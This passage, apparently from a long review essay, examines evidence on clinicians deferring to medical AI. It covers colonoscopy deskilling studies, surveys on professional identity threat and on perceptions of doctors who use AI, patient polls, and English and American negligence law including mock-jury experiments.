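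Software has had a clearer effect when it took over one well-defined job. In a small American trial from 2023, Nayak and colleagues studied 32 people with type 2 diabetes who needed to find the right dose of long-acting insulin. Normally a clinician adjusts the dose over several weeks, using the patient's blood sugar readings. Half the patients instead reported their readings at home to a voice assistant, which adjusted the dose using rules a clinician had approved. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while at least half of the patients with usual care had not reached theirs when the trial ended at eight weeks.

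The software's advantage was that it could respond to each reading, while a clinician with many other patients might take weeks to do so. It probably didn't have better judgement than the clinicians, since it was following their rules. The clinician defers to it on a whole class of small decisions, but within limits she has set in advance. With only 32 patients, the trial couldn't show whether faster adjustment prevents the later complications of diabetes, or reveal rare dangerous mistakes. Even so, reaching the right dose matters more directly to a patient than having good notes.

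### Colonoscopy after the software arrives

These trials measured care while the software was running. Most of the evidence on what happens to clinicians' own abilities comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software marks suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials it raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

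*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The same 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did the examinations in both periods. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

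Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that this heavier workload may explain the fall in adenoma detection. The patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, although this was offset to some extent by a higher proportion of men. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been partly due to luck.

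Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". That pattern makes it less likely that a few careless doctors were responsible, but it can't rule out workload, because a national suspension would have made all four centres busier at once.

The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it seems. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the change as before (0.063 and 0.062), and eight cancers compared with six. These numbers are too small to be reassuring by themselves, but they suggest that doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

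*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and called the Polish result an early signal. Later studies have not confirmed it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had the software in half its rooms. Over three years, detection did not decline in the rooms without it, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a modest loss.

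In February 2026 Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted a different problem in the Japanese data, which was that doctors had found more invasive cancers without the software than with it. They suggested that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so differences between the patients were a more likely cause. This seems plausible, since a doctor would rarely overlook something so large because the software had drawn a box around something else. But Henry and East also raised a more general worry, which fits Ranji's argument, about the adenoma detection rate. A high rate used to show that a doctor had inspected the whole bowel carefully.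 If software raises the rate by marking tiny growths already on the screen, the rate may no longer predict who will get cancer.

The most direct check on the Polish result came from Norway in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better than their rate before. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group clearly lost or gained skill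 after it was removed.

Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, whose results may be compatible. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after permanently losing access to it. If doctors relax when they are used to having help, they may start concentrating again once they know it isn't coming back. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability, and it fits the Polish doctors better, since people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to find an adenoma.

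A temporary lapse can still harm patients. If the software fails one morning, the doctors using it will be in the position of the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones. Hospitals sometimes schedule regular days without AI in the hope of preserving skills. The Polish centres had such days, and the fall appeared on them, so if the software did cause the fall, those days did not prevent it.

### Training people who have never worked without it

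In May 2026, Keren, Desai and West discussed in *JAMA* the difference between deskilling and what Kao calls never-skilling. An experienced doctor whose performance slips may recover with practice, and she remembers what she could once do. A doctor who trained with AI from her first day may have no earlier skill to regain, and may not realise what she lacks.

There is much less evidence about this second problem. All the Polish doctors were experienced. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and a few did far fewer in the last phase, 14 in one case, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Nobody in either study learned colonoscopy with the software from the beginning. Orzeszko and colleagues, whom Okumura cites, reported in 2025 that using detection software in early training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The software might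 therefore teach skills as well as replace them, perhaps by showing trainees growths they would have missed.

How a trainee uses the software probably matters. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality mentions the "generation effect", in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A trainee who commits to her own reading before seeing the software's marks gets practice and immediate feedback, while one who starts with the marks may learn mainly to agree with them. The Swedish radiologists read each scan before turning the marks on, though they already knew the scan's score.

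The Swedish trial also shows how saving work can reduce opportunities to learn. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read scans alone. Under standard double reading, a newer radiologist can read any scan because a colleague will read it too. With the software, she could read only the 7% or so that still had two readers. This needn't harm her training, because earlier studies found 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening among scans with the top score, so she would see most of the cancers in a fraction of the time. But she would see few ordinary scans, and might come to think that healthy breasts look more suspicious than they do. Practice on stored scans could correct this.

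In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills the next generation will need to retain. Hospitals have to answer this before they can judge whether the loss of a skill is serious. Training takes time and sometimes exposes patients to beginners' mistakes, so requiring a skill that no longer helps anyone would be wrong.

### When a lost skill matters

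A clinician's ability to do something unaided is valuable mainly because patients may need it, though people who oppose deferring to AI often treat deskilling as a harm in itself. Losing the skill counts against deferring if someone still needs it to check the software, to work when the software breaks down, or to handle cases it can't.

Breakdowns alone rarely make a strong case against relying on software. Suppose software raises detection by g percentage points when it works, and relying on it lowers detection by l points when it doesn't. If it is unavailable for a share d of patients, it does more good than harm on average when (1 − d)g is greater than dl, or d is less than g/(g + l). With the 8.1-point gain from the colonoscopy trials and the 6-point loss from Poland, it would have to be unavailable for more than 57% of patients to do net harm. In the Swedish trial, software failure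 affected 342 of about 53,000 scans, or 0.6%. Those women had standard double reading instead, which was possible only because the hospital still had radiologists who could do it. A long failure in a hospital without such radiologists would be much worse than the average suggests, so hospitals need some staff who keep the skill, but not every clinician has to.

The calculation assumes that the 8.1-point gain is real, and the Polish study gives a reason to doubt it. Before the software arrived, the centres in that study found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the software and 22.4% without it. The software appears to add almost three points if only the later figures are compared, but if it caused the fall from 28.4%, patients were no better off even when it was running, and may have been worse off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that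 some of the benefit in randomised trials may likewise come from doctors performing worse on days without AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance or workload, but the possibility that patients gain nothing even when the software is running is more serious than an occasional breakdown. Colonoscopy software can only mark what the camera shows, so even when it works perfectly, a doctor needs most of her skill to steer the camera and inspect every fold.

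AHRQ describes clinicians turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output. Reviewers who no longer make decisions may gradually lose the ability to recognise a wrong one. Opponents of autonomous AI can treat this as a reason to keep clinicians practising, while Emanuel and his co-authors treat it as a reason to remove them from the decision. Both responses make sense, and the choice depends on whether practised reviewers improve on the software's results. If they do, a hospital should pay for the practice. If they don't, deskilling has removed a check that wasn't helping patients, and the hospital can look for the software's errors in other ways. In the Swedish trial, biopsies and the cancer registry showed which scans the readers had got wrong, without a radiologist having to look at the images again.

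Unusual cases provide the best reason to preserve a skill. Most of the 11 cancers that the Spanish software rated as low-risk were subtle, and standard double reading found them. If radiologists lost the ability to find such cancers, a registry would count them only after they had grown or caused symptoms. A hospital could have a few radiologists keep reading a random sample of low-risk scans, which would maintain their skills and might reveal a type of cancer that the software regularly misses.

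Surgery shows that a profession can safely let some skills fade. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told Tanner that he used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic operations would deal with complications. He recalled thinking, "They don't know how to open the abdomen." Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to know, because better techniques let them manage many of those complications without open surgery. Requiring every surgeon to keep practising open abdominal surgery would have given some patients larger wounds, with little benefit for most.

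But Chehade's younger colleagues could still treat complications, because they had learned another way to do it. Until that method was good enough, patients needed somebody who could open the abdomen, and some presumably still do, since "many" complications is not all of them. A radiologist who stops reading low-risk mammograms has no second method for finding a cancer that the software has missed. Her skill will become as dispensable as the one Chehade worried about only when something else can find those cancers, such as a second program that makes different mistakes.

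## Surveys, interviews and experiments on professional identity

If a hospital asks its radiologists to leave low-risk mammograms to software, some may object that the software misses cancers, which the hospital can check. Others may feel that reading mammograms is what makes them radiologists. Researchers study this second reaction as identity threat, mostly with questionnaires and often by asking about systems that don't exist.

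### How researchers measure identity threat

Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, developed a measure that later researchers have adapted. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians, who first read about an imaginary program called Sherlock, modelled on IBM's Watson. When a doctor presses a button in a patient's record, Sherlock produces a one-page treatment recommendation with up to 40 pages of explanation. The participants then rated their agreement with a list of statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

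The measure of professional identity threat has two parts, one about the doctor's standing as an expert and one about her role as an independent provider of care. Separate statements cover her sense of self and her resistance to the program.

| Topic | Sample statements |
|---|---|
| Standing as an expert | "I fear that when using the system, physicians may lose their expert status"; similar fears about rank in the hospital and replacement of whole specialties |
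| Role as an independent care provider | Fears of less job autonomy, less control over decisions and tests, and being "less able to treat their patients well" |
| Sense of self | "Using Sherlock makes me feel less competent" |
| Resistance | "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions" |

People who feared for their role as care providers tended to resist Sherlock (a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Fears about status were more weakly correlated with resistance, at 0.38, and that correlation disappeared once the researchers allowed for fears about the care role. Control over patients' care therefore seems to matter more to resistance than status. This is somewhat to clinicians' credit, since status is the part of professional identity with the least moral weight. People whose sense of self was under threat also resisted more.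 The paper's abstract describes that relationship as negative, but the correlation it reports is positive, at 0.49.

Some of the relationship between threat and resistance comes from the wording of the statements used to measure them. Doctors who agree with one of the threat statements fear having less control over ordering tests, and those who agree with one of the resistance statements don't want any change in how they order tests. Anyone who agrees with the first is likely to agree with the second.

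The measure also counts some concerns about patients as threats to identity. A doctor who fears that a program will make physicians "less able to treat their patients well" gets a higher score whether she is worried about her role or has noticed that the program gives bad advice. The participants also had little reason to think Sherlock was better than a good doctor. They were told only that its recommendations agreed 90% of the time with those of renowned tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment. Someone who resisted Sherlock was therefore not necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

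### Students feel more threatened than doctors

Students in this survey scored higher than physicians for threats to the care role (3.25 versus 2.72) and threats to standing (3.05 versus 2.38). *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* reports a similar difference between 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany, who answered a different set of six questions about AI in general in late 2024 and early 2025. The students' average was 0.69 standard deviations higher, a fairly large gap. The two groups had almost identical expectations of how AI would change medical practice, so the students' higher scores did not simply reflect a prediction of bigger changes.

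Jussupow and colleagues suggest that experienced physicians believe they have skills no system can replace, whereas students have yet to develop theirs. Students also have a whole career at stake. Both surveys compared different people at one point in time, so they can't show whether today's students will feel less threatened as they gain experience. Some may avoid the specialties they think AI will take over. Jussupow and colleagues worry that this would leave fewer doctors able to evaluate the systems, but they didn't follow students to see which specialties they chose.

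The German participants were generally optimistic about AI and expected it to make diagnoses quicker and more accurate, with average agreement of about 4 out of 5. But those with the highest expectations did not clearly feel less threatened, so showing hospital staff that a system works well may not reassure them. The threat score needs careful interpretation, because participants agreed most strongly that AI would require them to keep updating their skills (3.93), which is true of most medical advances. They were close to neutral on whether AI would make their expertise less special (2.82) or weaken patients' trust (2.83).

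### Explanations and signatures

These surveys can't show what causes the threat. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested three possible causes in an experiment with 292 people in Germany (278 medical students, eight physicians and six nurses). Each participant read about one of eight versions of an imaginary program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The versions differed in whether the program explained its risk score, whether it gave detailed treatment advice, and whether the clinician had to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm her plan.

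Requiring a signature raised identity threat by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and explaining the score raised threat by 0.35. Detailed advice had no detectable effect. An explanation might be threatening because it shows a doctor the program doing what she was trained to do. But explanations also raised trust in the program by about half a point, and people who trusted it more felt slightly less threatened. Overall, the two influences roughly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 0.07 points that could easily be due to chance.

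Even the signature had a modest effect, with a simple correlation with threat of only 0.12. The average threat score across all versions was 1.9, so most participants disagreed that the program reduced their control. Jussupow's students scored much higher. The two studies used different questions, but a program with one defined job may be less threatening than an all-purpose adviser like Sherlock. If so, clinicians might find it easier to hand over a narrow class of tasks than to consult a machine about everything.

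Ackerhans and colleagues recommend that systems avoid asking for individual sign-off where possible, and that the law free practitioners from having to validate the output. This might make clinicians more comfortable, but it conflicts with Parsons and Rodman's view that a clinician should think about the decision and answer for it. A doctor has good reason to object to signing off if she has two seconds to do it and can't check the score, but much less reason if she has time to examine the patient. The experiment measured how threatened people felt without distinguishing between these situations.

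Clinicians say they want explanations from AI, whatever the effect on their sense of identity. In the second part of the 2026 German study, 68 other clinicians each read about AI advising on intensive care, emergency triage or cancer treatment. They tended to agree that an explanation should come before trust (3.6 to 4.0 out of 5, depending on the case) and to disagree that trust could make up for a missing explanation (2.4 to 2.7). Answers were similar for the emergency case, even though the doctors in it had little time. Taken literally, these answers count against deferring to a reliable but opaque system. But the same clinicians presumably accept many laboratory results without knowing how the analyser works, so their answers may not predict what they would do with a system they had used for years.

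### Does feeling threatened change what clinicians do?

Identity threat affects patients only if it changes how clinicians behave. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by asking 201 psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service whether they intended to use generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in their clinical work. About a third were fully qualified, and most of the rest were trainees.

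The researchers began with a standard model of why people adopt technology, based on how useful people think a tool is, how easy they find it, and whether colleagues and supervisors favour it. These factors explained 78.3% of the variation in people's intentions. Adding threats to the care role raised the figure to only 78.7%, and adding threats to the sense of self instead gave the same result. With the other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in threat to the care role went with a fall of 0.20 standard deviations in intention, compared with a rise of 0.67 for perceived usefulness. When the model included both kinds of threat, neither was reliably related to intention, probably because the two overlap so much.

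The gain of 0.4 points may understate the importance of threat. People who say a tool would help them at work will mostly also say that they intend to use it, which leaves little for any other factor to explain. Feeling threatened might also lead a psychologist to decide that the tool is useless, and that effect would then count towards usefulness in the model. Or someone who already thinks AI writes poor reports may resent the idea that it could do her job. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

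The psychologists' explanations also suggest that threat to identity is one barrier among several. Of the 146 who gave reasons for not using AI, 70 mentioned ethical concerns, mainly about confidentiality. Threats to professional identity and distrust of the output each came up 36 times. The identity concerns included losing skills, weakening the relationship with clients, and feeling that using AI would be cheating. Pye and colleagues accept that the fear of losing skills may be a sensible judgement about a real trade-off rather than a defence of identity. They would need evidence about the skills themselves to tell which it is.

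Intending to use AI also differs from intending to defer to it. A psychologist who has ChatGPT draft a letter and then rewrites it has used the tool without giving up any clinical judgement. Another might never consult ChatGPT but be willing to let validated software score a risk assessment.

Jussupow and colleagues suggest that doctors who feel threatened may reject AI advice as soon as it contradicts them, and so make mistakes. Researchers could test this by measuring threat first, then giving clinicians cases with known answers along with an AI's advice. If threatened clinicians rejected more of the AI's correct advice without correcting more of its mistakes, their resistance would be bad for patients. If they also corrected more mistakes, their resistance might be useful, especially with a weak system. None of these surveys included such cases, so a high threat score is not evidence that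 a clinician is wrong to resist.

### What colleagues think of a doctor who relies on AI

A clinician who is comfortable with a machine may still worry about how she looks to other doctors. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested how 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American health system, saw a physician who used AI. All of them read about a physician who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug, and the recommendation was the same in every version. One version did not mention AI, in another the physician relied on generative AI to make the decision, and in a third she used it as "an additional level of verification".

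| | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Quality of the healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Relying on AI lowered the physician's competence score by 2.28 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for an experiment of this kind. Describing the AI as a check reduced this drop by a little over half.

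Part of this penalty may be a fair inference, since a physician who needs AI for a routine diabetes decision may be less able to manage without it. But participants also seem to have marked down the care itself. The physician's lower skill without AI doesn't explain why her patient should have a worse healthcare experience, and the clinical skill score included a rating of how appropriate the recommendation was, although every participant saw the same recommendation.

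Such a penalty can discourage a doctor from deferring even when the machine is right. Suppose software is better than she is at choosing diabetes drugs. If she follows it, her patients do better, but colleagues who notice may think less of her and refer fewer patients to her. If she protects her reputation by overriding it and choosing a slightly worse drug, the patient is worse off, but colleagues see an independent decision and may never hear how the patient got on. Fear of being sued may instead push her to follow the machine, but that is also self-protection and doesn't depend on what is best for the patient.

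She might also follow the software and keep quiet about it. Her patients would still benefit, but the hospital could no longer compare her decisions with the software's or find out when she was right to override it. Or she could use AI only to check a decision she had already made. Yang and colleagues recommend this order because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may stop considering alternatives. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better, so using AI only as a check, though more respectable, may not be more accurate.

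A hospital could reduce the penalty by requiring all its doctors to follow the software on a certain class of prescriptions. Following it would then give no one a reason to doubt an individual doctor's skill, just as a surgeon loses no respect by waiting for the swab count. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

The size of the penalty may depend on when and where it was measured. Yang and colleagues collected the answers in August and September 2024, from volunteers on a mailing list of about 4,000, using one routine case. The participants rated AI's ability to make such an assessment more accurate at 4.3 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. People who think a tool is only slightly useful will naturally doubt a doctor who depends on it, and doctors who have since seen better systems may be more forgiving. The researchers expect attitudes to change.

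The public marks doctors down less for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors, some of which said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, people rated the doctor's competence at 3.85 when the advertisement did not mention AI and at 3.58 to 3.71 when it did, a difference of 0.16 to 0.30 standard deviations. Mentioning AI also made them less willing to book an appointment, and even mentioning it for paperwork lowered the ratings. An advertisement promoting AI may put people off more than a doctor's explanation during a visit would, but the result gives doctors another reason not to mention that they use it.

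### The work that people want to keep

Clinicians defend some parts of their work more than others. In the 2026 German survey, students and clinicians rated AI as most important for simplifying administration (2.73 out of 3), followed by making diagnosis more accurate and efficient (2.50), and least important for communication between doctor and patient (1.93). They were therefore quite ready to accept help with diagnosis, the part of medicine that people often expect doctors to guard most closely.

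What counts as administration varies between professions. Many of the NHS psychologists who already used AI had it draft letters or session notes, but others feared that automating notes and reports would make them reflect less on their clients, because writing the notes helps them work out what is wrong. A psychologist who hands over her notes may therefore give up some of her judgement, while a radiologist might be glad to have her report typed for her. Yet 58 of the 115 psychologists who described their use of AI had it help directly with clinical work, such as planning sessions or developing a formulation, an account of what causes and maintains a client's difficulties, so some may already have given up work that others consider central to the profession.

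Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium about a planned tool that would help interpret prostate scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. The radiologists talked mostly about whether such software reads scans well. One complained that it "will never say that it doesn't know", and another that it flags many things that aren't cancer. The urologists, who see the patients, emphasised what scans don't show. One said that patients differ in age, other illnesses and psychology, and that a doctor must explain to some men that they have cancer but don't need treatment.

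Specialists in each field may have been protecting their territory, but they were also describing the work they know best. Radiologists are well placed to notice false alarms, and urologists to notice when a man is too frightened to accept monitoring. The interviews can't separate these two explanations, but a false alarm is a problem whatever someone's motive for reporting it.

The radiologists were also less attached to having the final say than the idea of identity threat might suggest. Several felt that AI had given them more work, because they still read every scan and now had to supervise the software too. One said that if radiologists had to check everything and remain responsible, the software was "not worth the money", and that it would be better if the developers took responsibility. Others wanted a larger role, in which doctors would steer how developers train the systems. They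 also felt pressure to adopt AI, from companies selling it and from a fear of being left behind.

Evidence comparing other specialties is more limited. In Jussupow's survey, five psychiatrists worried more about their standing than about their care role, while five surgeons worried more about their care role. Groups this small could differ by chance, and the survey had very few participants from radiology or pathology, where doctors use AI most. This research also largely omits nurses, although a hospital that removed physicians from a decision might leave nurses to carry it out.

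### Who patients think should decide

Clinicians often justify keeping a decision by saying that patients want a person to make it. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November Gallup poll in which over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, as long as a clinician could review and override them. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) presents the result as a difference in comfort between patients and doctors.

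*Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) gives a main figure for clinicians that measures their beliefs about patients, not their own comfort with AI. It reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points below the patients' own figure. A clinician could underestimate her patients' comfort while being entirely comfortable with AI herself. But if she wrongly thinks they would object, she may refuse to defer to AI on their behalf.

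Americans appear much less willing in other polls. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that only one in four were comfortable with their doctor using AI. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the same Pew Research Center survey, 47% expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while only 10% expected it to improve them.

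The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup's question included a clinician who could step in, while "relied on" suggests a doctor who has stopped thinking for herself. The Gallup majority therefore supports keeping a human in the loop. The poll does not show that most patients would accept autonomous AI, or how they would feel about a doctor who could override the machine but almost never did.

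Koshmanova and colleagues surveyed 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer, with an average age of 67. About 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis of the disease, but only 45% wanted it used for their own. Another 45% were unsure and 10% refused. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human contact and 48% about accountability for errors. All the men came from one hospital. Most had little experience of AI and the questionnaire described a hypothetical tool, so their views might change after they had used a real one.

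Interviews with 16 patients helped explain the hesitation. They wanted a physician to take responsibility, explain the result and support them. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. A physician could do all of this and still let software read the scan. The patients disagreed about whether a doctor should tell them she had used AI. One compared it to a plumber's choice of tools, which he would never ask about, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some of the physicians feared that telling patients would only confuse them. If doctors conceal their use of AI to avoid confusion or protect their reputations, patients like the second one lose a choice they wanted.

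The patients were also more willing to forgive a doctor's mistake than a machine's, apparently because a doctor is an identifiable person who can explain herself. How much this should affect who decides depends on how much worse they consider the machine's mistake. In the invented figures used earlier, software missed 3 bleeds per 1,000 scans and radiologists missed 8. On those figures, a patient should prefer the radiologists only if she thinks a bleed missed by software is more than about 2.7 times (8 ÷ 3) as bad as one missed by a radiologist.

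Pollsters could ask people to make this kind of choice, giving them error rates for software alone, clinicians alone and the two together. Gallup's condition that a clinician can override the AI would lead to more mistakes on some tasks, even though it may sound safer. Some patients might still choose it knowing about the extra mistakes, and their answer would be much better evidence of what they want from a clinician.

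## Who is blamed: negligence law and mock-jury studies

Patients who want a physician involved in an AI diagnosis also have someone to sue if the diagnosis is wrong. A negligence case often depends on whether the physician's care met the legal standard. Courts have hardly begun to decide how that standard applies to physicians who defer to AI or override it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports experts saying that there are few precedents even in radiology. Most of the evidence therefore comes from legal scholarship and from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

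### The standard of care

English law compares a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of her specialty. The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), about a man who suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without a relaxant drug or restraint. Accepted practice varied at the time, and the hospital won. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

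*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to insert a breathing tube. The House of Lords, then the highest court, made clear that the medical opinion supporting a doctor must also have a logical basis. It thought the opinion in this case did, so the defendant won again. Together the two cases protect a doctor who does what respectable colleagues do, unless a judge finds their reasons illogical.

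This exception could become important for AI. If custom alone set the standard, radiologists could ignore better software without legal risk as long as most of their colleagues did. Under *Bolitho*, a patient can argue that the custom is out of date. English courts have already used the case to question a doctor's failure to refer a patient for an available diagnostic test, which was illogical even though the chance of serious harm was small.

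American and German negligence law have the same basic structure, but different people decide whether the care was reasonable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in the United States a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, an independent expert chosen by the court is often the decisive influence. Both countries used to tie reasonable care closely to customary practice, but now use a more flexible standard based on what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

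None of these standards requires a doctor to be right, so a radiologist who defers to a wrong output or overrides a correct one may still have acted reasonably.

### Does the law require doctors to defer to a better machine?

Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors in some fields to use machines once the machines were demonstrably better than people at diagnosis. Amelie Berz of the University of Oxford is more cautious. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (*Medical Law Review*, 2026), she argues that a doctor does not breach her duty of care merely by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor.

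One of her reasons is that courts would lack evidence of how likely the machine was to be wrong about this patient, and of whether following it would have improved on this doctor's judgement. Published accuracy figures seldom provide this evidence, because they may come from very different patients and usually describe doctors on average.

Courts are also wary of using statistics about groups to prove what happened to one person. In a case Berz mentions, about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, the court considered whether a doubling of the risk could be enough to prove causation. On this reasoning, if 10 in 10,000 women fall ill without the pill and 21 in 10,000 fall ill with it, the pill accounts for 11 of the 21 illnesses, so it probably caused any particular one. The argument works only if the data are sound and fit the person suing, and Berz thinks data about AI rarely meet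 both conditions.

She is also concerned about fairness. Software might improve a hospital's average results while making more mistakes with patients who have rare conditions or belong to groups missing from the training data. A duty to follow the software would sacrifice those patients to benefit the rest.

Berz does think that a duty to follow a machine's recommendation could arise if three conditions held:

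1. Using the machine is lawful and suits the patient. A regulator has approved it, for example, and the patient is of the kind it was designed for.
2. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the English health service, has endorsed it for this use, or using it has become normal practice.
3. The doctor can find out, in clinical terms, why the machine made this recommendation.

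Even then, the doctor could override the machine if she had a good reason, such as a fact about the patient or a known weakness of the software. General unease about AI would not be enough. This is close to Lange's view that a clinician should defer by default and that her disagreement alone is no reason to stop deferring. A court could assess a radiologist's written reason such as "the marked area is a calcium deposit", but not "I don't trust this program".

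Following an endorsed system would ordinarily count as reasonable too, but not always. Berz imagines a diagnostic tool that misses a brain tumour and a doctor who stops investigating because of the result. The doctor could be negligent if she had used the tool for something it wasn't designed to do or ignored other signs of a tumour. She might also have a duty to investigate further if the stakes were very high and the result came with no intelligible explanation.

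Doctors and hospitals also need to keep records of what the software advised and what the doctor did about it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the employee's evidence. If a hospital deleted its software's outputs, a court might likewise look more favourably on the claimant's evidence. The records would also let the hospital apply Meehl's test and find out which doctors were usually right when they overrode the software.

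Berz concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI, though one may develop as systems improve and professional expectations change. Her demand for good evidence is easier to defend than her demand for an explanation. She accepts that doctors can rely on drugs because drugs have met clear standards of safety and efficacy, which is a reason to test software equally well. If software for finding bleeds had passed large trials in hospitals like the radiologist's own, its opacity would be a weak excuse for ignoring it. Holm points out that heat maps, which Berz suggests as one form of explanation, can also mislead.

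Her point that a machine may outperform the average doctor but not a particular one also applies to doctors who are worse than average. A radiologist in that position would have more reason than her colleagues to defer to the machine, because English law holds every doctor to the same minimum standard and doesn't accept lack of skill as a defence.

### What mock jurors decide

Unlike English judges, American jurors usually don't have to explain their decisions, so researchers have used experiments to find out how AI affects those decisions. In a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 American adults considered malpractice cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five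 versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the 2025 experiment, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with about 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56% sided with the patient in the bleed case when nobody mentioned AI. Compared with that baseline, a correct AI flag raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points, while a miss by the AI lowered it by only about six. Bettelheim's November 2026 report on mock-jury research uses figures from the same experiment.

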